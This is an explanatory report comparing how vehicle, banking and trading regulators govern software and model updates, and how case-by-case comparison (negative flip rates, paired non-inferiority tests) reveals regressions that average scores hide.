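NHTSA has begun work on the first federal standards for how automated vehicles drive. Under the rulemaking agenda, the agency plans to identify "behavioral competencies" and test each one in an objective and repeatable way. The Office of Management and Budget lists the project at the pre-rule stage, with a first request for public comment due in October 2026. Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

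Guidance may come sooner. NHTSA is updating its 2017 advice to developers, and Fischer expects the new version to address remote software updates. Like the 2017 version, it will be voluntary, so a company could ignore any advice on staged release without breaking a rule.

A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, would go further. It would forbid the sale of an automated driving system (ADS) unless its maker has prepared a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. NHTSA would have until 30 September 2027 to write a standard requiring a safety case "for each ADS version". The maker would have to provide the safety case on request but would not have to wait for approval.

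As introduced, the bill would make a company explain how each version handles school buses, emergency vehicles and local traffic law. No federal rule now requires a company to write any of this down. But the bill doesn't define "version", so a company that changes its software every few weeks could argue that most of the changes don't create a new one. The safety case also wouldn't have to compare the new software with the old, so a version could meet every requirement and still fail in situations that the previous version handled well. The bill has no provision for shadow mode, staged release or rollback.

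A House panel advanced the bill on 10 February (Bloomberg Government, *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads*, 2026). By June, the committee responsible for vehicle safety had still not reached bipartisan agreement on it (Peters, Fischer and Little, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, 2026).

Another committee made more progress with automated trucks and buses, voting 62 to 2 in May for a $580 billion transport bill that would give the department two years to write a safety standard for them. Peters and colleagues explain that makers would need a safety case showing that an automated truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. Wilson (2026) reports in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* that campaigners were petitioning House Democrats in November to abandon the bill.

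### California's permits

The states license drivers and enforce traffic law, and some use these powers to control where driverless cars may operate. California requires a permit, and the deployment rules its Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in 2018 tie each permit to an operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the vehicle may drive itself. A company that wants to go beyond those conditions must ask the department to amend the permit.

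An update that lets a car use freeways would therefore need the department's agreement if the permit excluded them. An update that changes how the car behaves on streets where it already drives generally would not, even if it carried more risk than the freeway update. The department has been revising these rules, so an operator planning an update should check the current text as well as the terms of its own permit.

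Under a California law that took effect in July 2026, a police officer can issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company must pass it on to the department within 72 hours. The state can therefore learn of dangerous manoeuvres that don't cause a crash, which companies don't have to report under the federal crash order. The department can restrict or suspend a company's permit without first proving a defect under federal law.

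The SELF DRIVE Act would stop states from banning the sale of a system that has a safety case or requiring their own reports of serious crashes. States would keep control of traffic law.

### UN Regulation 156 and failed installations

Many countries outside the United States use type approval, in which a government authority approves a vehicle model before the maker can sell it. Updates are a problem for this system because a car may run very different software a year after its approval. UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, is the main response so far. The European Union has applied it to all new vehicles since July 2024.

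The regulation requires each maker to have a *software update management system*, a set of documented processes that an approval authority audits. Before each update, the maker must identify which vehicles will receive it and confirm that the new software is compatible with them. It must also assess whether the update affects any system the authority approved or any other system the car needs to operate safely. If the update changes an approved system in a relevant way, the maker must get an extension or a new approval from the authority before releasing it.

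The vehicle must also have enough power to complete the installation, and the driver must be told what will change. If an update fails or stops partway, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state, meaning one without unreasonable risk. A car that will not drive after a failed installation could meet this requirement without restoring the previous version.

This duty is much narrower than its wording might suggest to someone who runs web services. It protects against an interrupted download, a flat battery or a corrupted file. If the new version installs correctly but then brakes too late for cyclists, the duty to restore the old version or make the vehicle safe does not arise, because the installation succeeded. The maker might have caught the problem when it assessed the update's effects, and the authority might have caught it if the change needed a new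 approval, but the regulation doesn't require the maker to keep the old version available once the new one is running.

### The 2026 UN rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for vehicles that do all the driving. It adopted two texts because countries take part under two treaties. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that use type approval. A parallel Global Technical Regulation is also open to countries such as the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles, but it has no force there unless the government writes it into national law. American officials said in January that they intended to publish the draft for public comment, according to *ADS* (2026), a page on the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs.

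The rules require an automated system to drive at least as well as a competent human. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records Japan's representative explaining that the rules rely more on a safety management system, a safety case and monitoring in service than on pass/fail criteria. The safety management system covers how the company finds and controls risks throughout the product's life, and outsiders audit it. Monitoring tests the safety case against what the vehicles do on the road. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* adds that makers must fit each vehicle with a data recorder and show that their simulators are credible.

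This structure has an advantage over a one-time test when software is updated, because the maker has to consider whether the claims in its safety case are still true, and its monitoring should reveal some that are not. Under type approval, a maker normally reports a change to an approved model to the authority, which decides whether the approval still stands, needs an extension or must be replaced.

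It is less clear how large a change must be to trigger a new review. In May 2026, weeks before the vote, the working group behind the rules listed "system updates and thresholds" among its topics for future work (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), which suggests its members did not consider the question settled. A threshold based on new functions, for example, would allow most retraining without a new review.

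The group has also been debating which problems found through monitoring should count as serious. One proposal for its guidance would treat a decline in performance as an unreasonable risk only after an analysis of its frequency and severity. This would sensibly avoid alarm over trivial faults, but a fleet-wide analysis could still understate a rare regression.

UN News expected the regulation to enter into force about a month after adoption. New UN Regulations under the type-approval treaty usually take at least six months, so manufacturers should confirm the date.

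### China's filing and approval rules

China requires vehicle makers to notify the government before remote updates and, for some updates, to get permission. In February 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the State Administration for Market Regulation issued a joint notice that tightened the system the ministry had set out in 2022. A maker first files information about its ability to manage updates and the vehicle models it can update, and then files each update. Further requirements depend on what the update changes.

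| Update | Requirement before release |
|---|---|
| Leaves the approved technical characteristics of the model alone | File with the ministry |
| Changes technical characteristics that formed part of the model's approval | File with test evidence, and get approval for the changed model |
| Adds or changes automated driving at Level 3 or above | Get the ministry's approval |
| Removes a safety defect | File a recall plan with the market regulator |

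Most driver-assistance software in Chinese cars is Level 2, so a change to it may need only a filing. A filing gives officials a record of what the maker released and when, but it doesn't mean the government has tested the new version. NHTSA has no such record for routine updates.

In April 2025 Reuters reported, from a transcript of a meeting between the ministry and car makers, that companies could no longer use remote updates to test and improve driver assistance in customers' cars, and would need approval before release. Other outlets called this a ban on public beta tests. In its own, milder account of the meeting, the ministry told car makers to test thoroughly, make the limits of their systems clear and avoid exaggerated advertising. The February notice calls for adequate testing and filing but does not ban beta programmes by name. The reported ban is therefore better treated as a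 sign of how officials may use their discretion than as the text of a rule.

The difference matters for staged release because a beta programme with volunteer owners is a form of canary release. A strict ban would stop a maker from learning how a new version works for a few hundred customers before releasing it to everyone else. Whether that makes the roads safer depends on what the maker does instead. It could use trained test drivers or go straight from private testing to the whole fleet.

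China's mandatory standard on software updates, GB 44496-2024, has applied to newly approved models since 1 January 2026, and models with earlier approvals have about two more years. Like UN Regulation 156, it requires the vehicle to return to a working version or enter a safe state after a failed installation. Neither requires this when software installs correctly but drives badly. China is also preparing its own rules on automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative said these rules build on the UN draft and add more detailed provisions.

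### Checking before release or acting on field evidence

One argument for checking updates before release is that pedestrians and other drivers have not agreed to take part in a trial of new software. A remote update can expose a whole city to a fault overnight, and a regulator that waits for evidence from the road will respond only after some people have been harmed or at least endangered. The regulator may not even know that an update has happened.

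Morrison, on the other hand, has called the American framework "elegant and effective". The reasoning, given in Autonomy Global's *Driving Autonomy, Defending Stability*, is that the framework leaves room for innovation while keeping a strong safety backstop. Much of its appeal is speed. If every driving update waited four months, as Fibresolve's change plan did at the FDA, a company that released one a month would have four in the queue, and some of them would fix hazards in vehicles already on the road.

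Regulators can also learn only so much about an update before its release. Researchers at the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers. No maker can do that for each version, so an authority that reviewed every update would still have to rely on simulations, track tests and a modest number of road miles. Most of this evidence would come from the maker.

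This is a strong argument against expecting approval to prove that a new version is safe overall, but not against testing it in known situations. Stopped school buses, traffic cones and flashing lights are foreseeable, and a maker can test every new version against them before release at little cost. The recent failures that Claims Journal lists, in construction zones and around school buses, involved situations of this kind. Even Morrison, the chief defender of the American approach, plans standards with objective tests for handling them. Makers will train for fixed tests, however, and a version could pass a published school-bus test but fail on a road with a different layout, so regulators would need to vary the scenarios.

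Requiring companies to test updates in known situations wouldn't have to delay releases. A rule could make a company run the tests and keep the results, as the SELF DRIVE Act would do with safety cases, and let NHTSA inspect them at any time. The company could still release a repair the same day, but if it had been careless, NHTSA might not look at its results until after a crash.

Without data on mileage or near misses, NHTSA has to wait for crashes or complaints to form a pattern before it can act on field evidence. That may take months if an update makes the software worse only in a rare situation. The SELF DRIVE Act would require makers of automated systems to report mileage every quarter, which would at least let the agency calculate crash rates. The requirement would expire after five years.

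## What financial regulators require when a model changes

Financial regulators treat the models banks use to assess customers and payments very differently from the algorithms that send orders to stock exchanges and other markets. In the United States, a bank generally doesn't need permission to change the models it uses to decide whom to lend to or to detect fraud and money laundering, and the federal guidance on making such changes is not binding. Before a trading algorithm goes live in the European Union, the firm must test it and limit how much it can trade. Much of the difference is due to how quickly problems appear. A bad credit model may take a year to show up in unpaid loans, while a bad trading algorithm can ruin a firm within an hour, as happened to the American broker Knight Capital in 2012.

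### The 2026 US guidance on bank models

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the three main federal bank regulators, replaced their 2011 guidance on models. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, describes the new guidance as most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

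The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that this is narrower than the 2011 definition. The new definition excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that aren't based on such theory. The guidance therefore covers retraining a fraud model, but a bank could reasonably decide that it doesn't cover a new rule blocking all large transfers to first-time payees, even if the rule stops more legitimate payments than the retraining does.

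The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* covers three kinds of checking. Developers *test* a model while they build it, for instance on borrowers they left out of the training data or on loans from a later period. *Validation* is a critical review of the design, data and results by people with enough independence and standing to force a change. In *monitoring*, the bank keeps checking whether the model still performs as expected when the bank's products, customers or market change. Both validation and monitoring can include comparing the model's predictions with what later happened.

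Under the guidance, how often a bank validates a model should depend partly on how often and how much the model changes, but the agencies don't say which changes call for a new validation. Banks generally validate a model before first using it, so whether a retrained credit model is validated before use may depend on whether the bank treats it as a new model or as an updated version of the old one. A bank may do no more than list and monitor a model it considers immaterial, meaning one that affects little business and serves no important purpose.

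One passage nearly describes a canary release. When a bank urgently needs to use a model before validation is finished, the agencies suggest telling the people affected about the model's limitations and either restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. A bank could follow this advice by sending only small loans to the new version at first. But the agencies present this as a way to manage an exception and don't suggest that a validated model should also begin with limited use.

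The agencies also list options for a bank whose model stops performing well. The bank can adjust the model, rebuild it or apply an *overlay*, which corrects the output without changing the model. For example, a bank might add two percentage points to every predicted default rate for restaurants after food prices rise. The agencies do not list returning to the previous version, although that may be the quickest remedy when the latest update caused the problem.

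### What the agencies removed

The 2011 guidance advised banks to validate material changes to a model. It also described parallel outcomes analysis, in which a bank compares the forecasts of both the original and the adjusted model with what actually happened. If the adjusted model did no better, the bank was to expect more work before switching to it. Lenders do something similar when they run a challenger credit model alongside the current one. The guidance also called for strict control of a model's code, so that only approved people could change it and every change was recorded.

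None of this advice is in the 2026 text. Banks can continue these practices, and many probably will, since they have spent 15 years building departments for them. The argument for the shorter text is that banks differ. A small lender with one simple scorecard gains little from procedures designed for a bank with thousands of models, and the OCC had already had to tell community banks that they didn't need to validate every model annually. But the omitted advice was the most useful for catching regressions, and an examiner who finds that a large bank replaced a credit model without comparing it with the old one now has less guidance to cite.

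The agencies now also state that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow the guidance. In a footnote, they keep the power to act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound banking. To act on a careless update, an examiner therefore has to show that it led to one of these.

### Laws that still apply to the decisions

Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US lender must tell a rejected applicant the main reasons for the decision, usually within 30 days. A model update can cause a lender to break this rule without making any decision worse. Suppose the old model relied heavily on missed payments and the new one relies on income, but the program that writes rejection letters still uses the old model's list of reasons. The lender will then give some applicants the wrong reasons, and testing the model's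 accuracy won't reveal the error. Regulation B also requires lenders to periodically revalidate a statistical scoring system if they want to use an applicant's age as a predictive factor.

Large banks can get approval to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold against loans. In the EU and the United Kingdom, they need the supervisor's agreement before making a material change to such a model. In the EU, a change is material if, for example, it cuts the bank's total risk-weighted credit exposure, the figure that determines its capital requirement, by 1.5% or more. Banks are also supposed to use the models' ratings when they lend, so waiting for approval can delay an update to a lending model. However, the supervisor is mainly protecting the bank's solvency, and a new version that treats one group of borrowers worse could leave the total capital requirement almost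 unchanged.

For models more generally, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority has kept firmer expectations than the American agencies. Its supervisory statement SS1/23, in effect since May 2024, applies to banks with approved capital models. The regulator expects these banks to put a named senior manager in charge of model risk and to have independent reviewers validate models. Supervisors can hold a bank to the statement, although it is not a set of rules either. It does not exclude generative AI.

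### Generative and agentic AI

The American guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks through a series of its own actions. The agencies excluded them because both are new and changing quickly. If a bank replaces the language model behind its loan-processing assistant, the guidance therefore does not apply, though the agencies expect the bank's general risk management to cover the change. An opinion article in American Banker criticizes this exclusion for leaving bankers to work out many of the questions themselves.

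In April the OCC promised that the agencies would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future", but they do not appear to have done so by early December 2026. Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now raise AI in every routine examination but have not required specific practices. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general would prefer a stricter approach from Congress.

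The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin issuing a framework for its examiners. "Super intelligence" is the federal government's new term for artificial intelligence in general, so the framework also covers ordinary systems. The framework (OCC, 2026) bases the level of control on what could happen if a system fails. By this standard, a simple rule-based program that can move money may need more control than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. The April guidance, by contrast, excludes rule-based software.

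The framework covers updates in more detail than the April guidance. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists several of the framework's suggestions. After a material change, a bank may reassess the risks and restate what the system is allowed to do, which data it can reach and when a human must step in. The bank may monitor average performance and also watch for rare events that could cause serious harm. For systems with more autonomy or more serious consequences, the bank may also plan and test how it would suspend the system, recover and fall back on another process.

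Morrison Foerster points out that the framework creates no new expectations or enforceable standards for banks. Almost every suggestion in it is something a bank "may" do, although a bank that followed them all would be well prepared to stage a release and reverse it.

### The EU's rules for trading algorithms

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets binding rules for how investment firms in the EU organise their algorithmic trading, in which a computer decides details such as the timing, price or size of orders with little or no human involvement. The United Kingdom kept the regulation when it left the EU.

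In the UK version, published as the Financial Conduct Authority's *Resilience of Trading Systems* (2017), Article 5 requires a firm to establish clear methods for developing and testing an algorithm before its deployment or "substantial update". A person chosen by senior management must authorise the release. The tests must show that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways, follows the trading venue's rules and won't contribute to market disorder, including under stressed conditions. Most of this testing takes place in an environment separate from the live systems. The firm may use one provided by a trading venue or a supplier, but it remains fully responsible for the tests.

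Then comes a step with no equivalent in the bank guidance. Under Article 8, *Controlled deployment of algorithms* (2020), a firm must set limits before it deploys a trading algorithm. The limits cover:

- the number of financial instruments, such as shares or bonds, that the algorithm trades
- the price, value and number of its orders
- the size of the positions it can build up
- the number of trading venues to which it sends orders

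Suppose a firm's current algorithm trades 200 stocks on five exchanges and may hold up to €50 million of stock. The firm starts a new version with five stocks on one exchange, a maximum order of €10,000, at most 1,000 orders a day and a position limit of €200,000. If a fault makes the new version buy without stopping, it reaches the position limit after 20 maximum-size orders. A 2% fall in prices would then cost the firm €4,000, compared with €1 million at the current algorithm's limit. The daily order cap limits losses from a different fault, in which the algorithm keeps buying and selling at a small loss but never holds much stock. With 500 purchases and 500 sales of €10,000 each, and a loss of 0.1% on each pair, it would lose €5,000 by the time it reached the cap.

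### How close this comes to a duty to stage a release

A firm that sets tight limits, watches the results and then raises the limits is doing a canary release. Article 8 comes close to requiring this, because a firm can't lawfully deploy an algorithm without limits. But the article doesn't require the first limits to be lower than later ones, or specify how long they must last or what the firm must see before raising them. A firm could set its limits at the full intended size on the first day and still comply with the wording, though it might have trouble defending that choice to a supervisor after an accident.

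The wording is also less clear about updates than about new algorithms. Article 5 mentions both deployment and substantial updates, while Article 8 mentions only deployment, so a firm that retrains an existing algorithm could argue that its existing limits are enough. The safer reading is that releasing a substantially changed version into the market counts as deployment. A firm that takes regressions seriously would lower the limits again even if the rules did not require it.

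Small trades can also mislead a firm about how an algorithm will handle large ones. An order for €10,000 of a widely traded share barely affects its price, but an order for €10 million can push the price up while the algorithm is still buying. An algorithm that reacts badly to price movements it causes may work well under tight limits and fail as the firm raises them. Each increase is therefore a new test, because earlier results are only partial evidence of how the algorithm will perform under the higher limit.

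After release, according to the list of articles in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, firms must also assess and validate their systems every year, run stress tests and manage material changes. Stress tests must include at least twice the firm's highest message volume and twice its highest trading volume from the previous six months. Before a firm makes a material change to its live systems, a person designated by senior management must review it. Firms must also keep records of each change to their trading software, showing what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it.

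Article 12 requires the firm to have an emergency stop, called kill functionality, that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every venue to which it is connected. Another part of the regulation, *General Organisational Requirements*, requires that compliance staff can always use this function or reach someone who can. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client each order came from, so that it can stop one algorithm and leave the others running.

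Cancelling orders gives the firm time to roll back to the earlier version of the algorithm without adding to its losses. It doesn't undo trades that have already gone through, so the firm may be left holding stock it never meant to buy.

### The American market rules

The United States has no close equivalent of Article 8. Its two main rules on the subject, both from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), protect the market in other ways.

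The market access rule of 2010 applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or let their customers do so. A broker must have automatic controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits, and orders that look like duplicates or mistakes in price or size. The broker must review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. The limits apply at all times to customers or to the whole firm, so they don't have to be tighter for an algorithm on its first day than for one that has run for years.

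Regulation SCI, adopted in 2014, mainly covers exchanges, clearing houses and the largest alternative trading platforms. These organizations must have procedures for testing their systems, report material changes to the SEC every quarter and notify it promptly of serious failures. The regulation does not cover most firms that run trading algorithms. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending it to the largest brokers, but withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

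| | EU Regulation 2017/589 | US market access rule | US Regulation SCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Investment firms that use trading algorithms | Brokers with direct access to a market | Exchanges, clearing houses and some large platforms |
| Testing before a change | Required for new algorithms and substantial updates | No specific requirement | Testing procedures required |
| Preset limits | For each algorithm before deployment, with further limits on all orders | On all orders, by customer or firm | None on trading algorithms |
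| Record of changes | Kept by the firm | No specific requirement for algorithms | Reported to the SEC every quarter |

The American approach is easier to enforce in one respect, because a broker's limits apply to every order, even if nobody has told the broker that an algorithm has changed. The EU's deployment controls depend on the firm recognising that a change is a deployment. The EU also requires permanent limits on orders, but neither kind of protection would necessarily stop an algorithm that makes poor decisions through orders of a normal size.

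### Two Sigma and the changes that bypassed review

In January 2025 the SEC settled a case of this sort with Two Sigma, a large New York investment firm that uses computer models to choose its funds' trades. The firm reviewed new models before trading with them, but a live model's behaviour still depended partly on parameters, numerical settings kept in a separate database. According to the SEC's order, many employees could change these settings without going through the normal approval process.

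Employees had recognised the weakness by March 2019, but the firm did not fix it until August 2023. From late 2021 one of its modellers used the weakness to make unauthorised changes to more than a dozen live models, which led the firm to make investments for its clients that it would not otherwise have made. As a result, some funds and accounts did about $165 million worse, and others did more than $400 million better.

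Two Sigma repaid the $165 million to the clients who had lost out. It also agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, partly for a separate violation of whistleblower protections. It neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings. In September 2025 federal prosecutors charged the modeller with fraud, alleging that the changes were meant to increase the modeller's own pay.

The SEC brought the case under the general duties of an investment adviser, which include acting in clients' interests, having adequate compliance procedures and supervising staff. It did not need a rule about algorithms. Like the American bank regulators' power over unsafe practices, these duties allow a regulator to punish poor control of models after the harm, but they don't specify how a firm should release a change.

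Clients as a group gained at least $235 million from the unauthorised changes, so a check on the firm's total returns could have made the altered models look like an improvement. The losses were visible only in the results of individual funds. Even those would have been hard to interpret, because a fund can have a bad year for many reasons and nobody reviewing the results knew the models had changed.

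Staging protects only against changes that pass through the release process. Shadow mode, a canary release and the preset limits of Article 8 all begin when someone submits a new version. At Two Sigma, the modeller changed settings without submitting one, so the changes applied at full scale immediately. Restoring the approved code would not have fixed the problem if the firm had left the altered settings in the database.

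A firm can close most of this gap with ordinary software controls. It can store the settings and code together as a single version, so that changing either one creates a new version that needs approval. It can also stop employees from editing live settings directly, and have a program compare the running model with the approved copy every few minutes and alert someone other than the person who built the model if the two differ.

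## Comparing the new version with the old before release

An update that a maker is permitted to release can still make errors that the old version did not. To find these errors using stored data, the maker has to compare the two versions case by case, because their total scores can hide them.

### What an average score hides

Suppose a supplier tests two versions of a scan-reading model on 1,000 stored scans. The old version gets 900 right and the new one 920. Matching the results scan by scan gives four groups.

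| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 40 |

The new version fixed 60 errors and made 40 new ones, for a net gain of 20. The two versions' scores would have been the same if the new version had got wrong none of the cases the old version got right, or as many as 80 of them.

Where the new errors fall also matters. Say 100 of the scans come from an older type of scanner, and the old version read 90 of them correctly. If this group contains 30 of the 40 new errors and only 5 of the 60 fixes, the new version reads 65 of the 100 correctly. A clinic that owns only the older scanner would see accuracy drop from 90% to 65%, even though the new version is more accurate overall.

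Forty scans are few enough for a radiologist to reread. Some will turn out to have wrong stored answers, and the errors on the rest will vary in importance, since a missed tumour is usually worse than a false alarm.

Researchers calculate the negative flip rate in two ways. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, divide the newly wrong cases by all cases, which gives 4% here. Sheng and Lu divide them by the cases the old version got right, which gives 4.4%. The two rates are close if the old version was accurate but can be far apart if it was not, so a maker that sets a limit on the negative flip rate has to state which calculation it uses.

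Lenders can make only part of this comparison. Their records show whether the people approved by the old model repaid, so they can count the good borrowers the new model would reject. But they usually can't count the bad loans the new model would add, because the people rejected by the old model have no loan to check.

### Real changes and random ones

Many language models can answer the same question differently each time, so if each version is run only once, some of the differences between their answers may be due to chance. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) put 2,000 exam questions to Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 ten times each and counted only changes too large to be random variation. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 percentage points higher overall, but it did reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. Its performance fell in physics and rose in law, economics and psychology.

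Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5, doing better on 15.3% of questions and worse on 12.7%. The 12.7% figure is less certain, because Cacioli found that randomly shuffling the version labels could produce as many declines.

Cacioli also compared single runs for the Llama pair. These missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes they showed were noise. Three runs per question would have given fairly stable results, so fixing this takes little extra computing. Repeated runs are unnecessary for a model that always gives the same output for the same input, as most credit-scoring models do.

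### Early research on preserving correct answers

A negative flip can do more harm than an ordinary error because people learn when to trust a model. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this with an online game in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. Paid workers judged whether objects were defective, with the help of a simulated assistant that was right 80% of the time. A worker who accepted its answer earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. Workers could also get the correct answer without the assistant, for no reward. To make money, they had to learn which objects the assistant got wrong, such as blue squares.

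Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers raised the assistant's accuracy to 85%. Workers did better if the update introduced no new errors, but if it moved the errors to objects on which they had learned to trust the assistant, they did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate version. Unlike radiologists, the workers had no expertise of their own to rely on, so the size of the effect may be different in a hospital.

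Bansal and colleagues also trained models to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. They measured compatibility, the share of the old model's correct answers that the new one also gets right. In the example of 1,000 scans, compatibility would be 860 out of 900, or 96%. In their tests it was between 40% and 76%, although every new model was better overall. Few makers would be updating from a model trained on only 200 examples, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to a typical update.

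Their remedy was to penalize the new model during training for errors on cases the old model got right. A small penalty preserved more of the old answers with little loss of accuracy, while a large one reduced accuracy more. Martinez, Gal and colleagues later adapted the penalty to individual users in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020). This improved the trade-off by about 20% on average, and by much more for a few people.

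Yan and colleagues showed that flips can occur even when the data and design stay the same. They compared two image-recognition models that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. Both were right 78.3% of the time, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. Replacing one with the other would therefore turn about one answer in twenty from right to wrong and correct about as many.

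To reduce negative flips, the researchers trained the new model to imitate the old one's outputs, with extra weight on images that the old one had classified correctly. In a test on a smaller model, negative flips fell from 6.44% of images to 2.35%, and the overall error rate hardly changed. Averaging the outputs of many models cut negative flips to 1.70%, but this took about 16 times as many parameters, and the old version also had to be an average of many models.

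Hospitals also use models to rank patients by risk, and there may be no single right or wrong answer for each patient. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (Ötles, Denton and Wiens, 2023) therefore compares models on pairs of patients, one who died and one who survived. A model orders a pair correctly if it gives the patient who died the higher risk. Rank-based compatibility is the share of the old model's correctly ordered pairs that the new model also orders correctly. An update that raises the AUC from 0.80 to 0.85 can still reverse up to 19% of the pairs the old model ordered correctly.

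On intensive-care records, a model retrained in the ordinary way correctly ordered 94.7% of the patient pairs that the old model had ordered correctly. Adding a compatibility term to the training raised this to 96.6%, with no statistically significant loss of AUC. Ötles and colleagues recommend counting individual patients when a model sends an alert above a fixed threshold, and pairs of patients when staff use the model's ranking to decide who needs attention first.

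### Language models in 2026

Recent work has found the same problem in language models, which many companies replace with a newer version while leaving the rest of the system unchanged. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) tested models on grading, from 0 to 3, how well a passage answers a search query. It kept the instructions fixed and changed only the model.

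The negative flip rate measures how often a new model gets wrong what the old one got right. With one set of instructions, it was 2.3% from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash and 28.0% from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini. The paper describes this last figure as a share of the older model's correct judgments, but its accuracy figures fit only if the 28% is a share of all judgments. GPT-4o Mini was right about 58% of the time, so GPT-5 Mini was wrong in nearly half of the cases that GPT-4o Mini had judged correctly.

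Overall accuracy rose from about 23% to 39% when Llama 3.1 replaced Llama 3. But 6.7% of all judgments were negative flips, meaning that Llama 3 got them right and Llama 3.1 got them wrong. These made up more than a quarter of the judgments Llama 3 had got right. Rolling back to Llama 3 would also cause negative flips, in 21.8% of all judgments.

Yu and colleagues also tried instructions that made the model work through a list of questions before giving a grade. With these instructions, GPT-5 Mini was slightly *more* accurate than GPT-4o Mini. A company therefore has to test a new model with the instructions the company uses, because good results elsewhere may not apply.

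A decline can also be confined to one kind of task or behaviour. In *MedSkill-E²* (2026), a study of medical AI agents, revising one agent's skills fixed 39 tasks and broke four, but on the 13 tasks on screening clinical evidence, it fixed one and broke three. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior—and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 2.44 points below GPT-4.1 on restraint in giving advice, while none of the eight other behaviours measured changed by more than 0.8 points. GPT-5.4 recovered most of the loss.

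A change outside the language model can also cause negative flips. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures them after a change of retriever, the component that finds documents for the model to read.

One possible safeguard is to keep the old version running and send it the cases that the new one seems likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu tried this with the riskiest 10% of requests. Of the three updates they highlight, only one showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points on a coding test. The old model corrected some of the new model's errors but also replaced some correct answers with wrong ones.

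### The paired non-inferiority test

A maker usually has to show that a new version is not much worse than the old one, within a margin fixed in advance. For sensitivity, only patients who have the disease count. Call their number *n*. Let *b* be the number whom the old version caught and the new one misses, and *c* the number whom the old version missed and the new one catches. With a margin *M*, the new version passes if:

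(*c* − *b*)/*n* − 1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*c* − *b*)²/*n*)/*n* > −*M*

The first term is the change in sensitivity. The second allows for chance, and using 1.96 gives a version that is worse by the full margin at most a 2.5% chance of passing. *Efficient Noninferiority Testing Procedures for Simultaneously Assessing Sensitivity and Specificity* sets out the data in this paired form, with a separate table for healthy patients because specificity needs its own test.

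The size of the study depends on how often the two versions disagree. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* uses the same quantity in its formula for showing that one test is better than another. For non-inferiority, suppose the versions are equally sensitive and disagree on a share *D* of the patients with the disease. The number of these patients needed for an 80% chance of passing is then approximately:

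*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *D*/*M*²

If the old version alone catches 4% of these patients and the new version alone catches another 4%, *D* is 8%. With a margin of 3 percentage points, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.08/0.0009, or about 700 patients, each tested with both versions. Testing each version on a different group would take far more, about 1,570 patients per group at a sensitivity of 90%.

In this example, the new version misses 28 patients that the old one caught and catches 28 that the old one missed. The test checks whether average sensitivity has fallen by more than 3 points. The estimated change is zero, with an allowance for chance of 2.1 points, so the update passes. It would still just pass with 57 newly missed and 57 newly caught. A doctor who has learned to rely on the model for a certain kind of patient also needs to know whether those patients are among the 28 newly missed.

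Seven hundred positive cases can be hard to find. If one person in 200 at a screening clinic has the disease, the clinic would need to screen about 140,000 people to find that many. The Fibresolve study had 83 positive cases. With the same rate of disagreement, its allowance for chance would have been about 6 points, so it could have met a 3-point margin only if the new version had done clearly better than the old one.

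### Gradual decline over many updates

If a maker tests each version only against the one before it and allows a drop of up to 3 percentage points each time, five updates could all pass and still reduce sensitivity from 90% to 75%.

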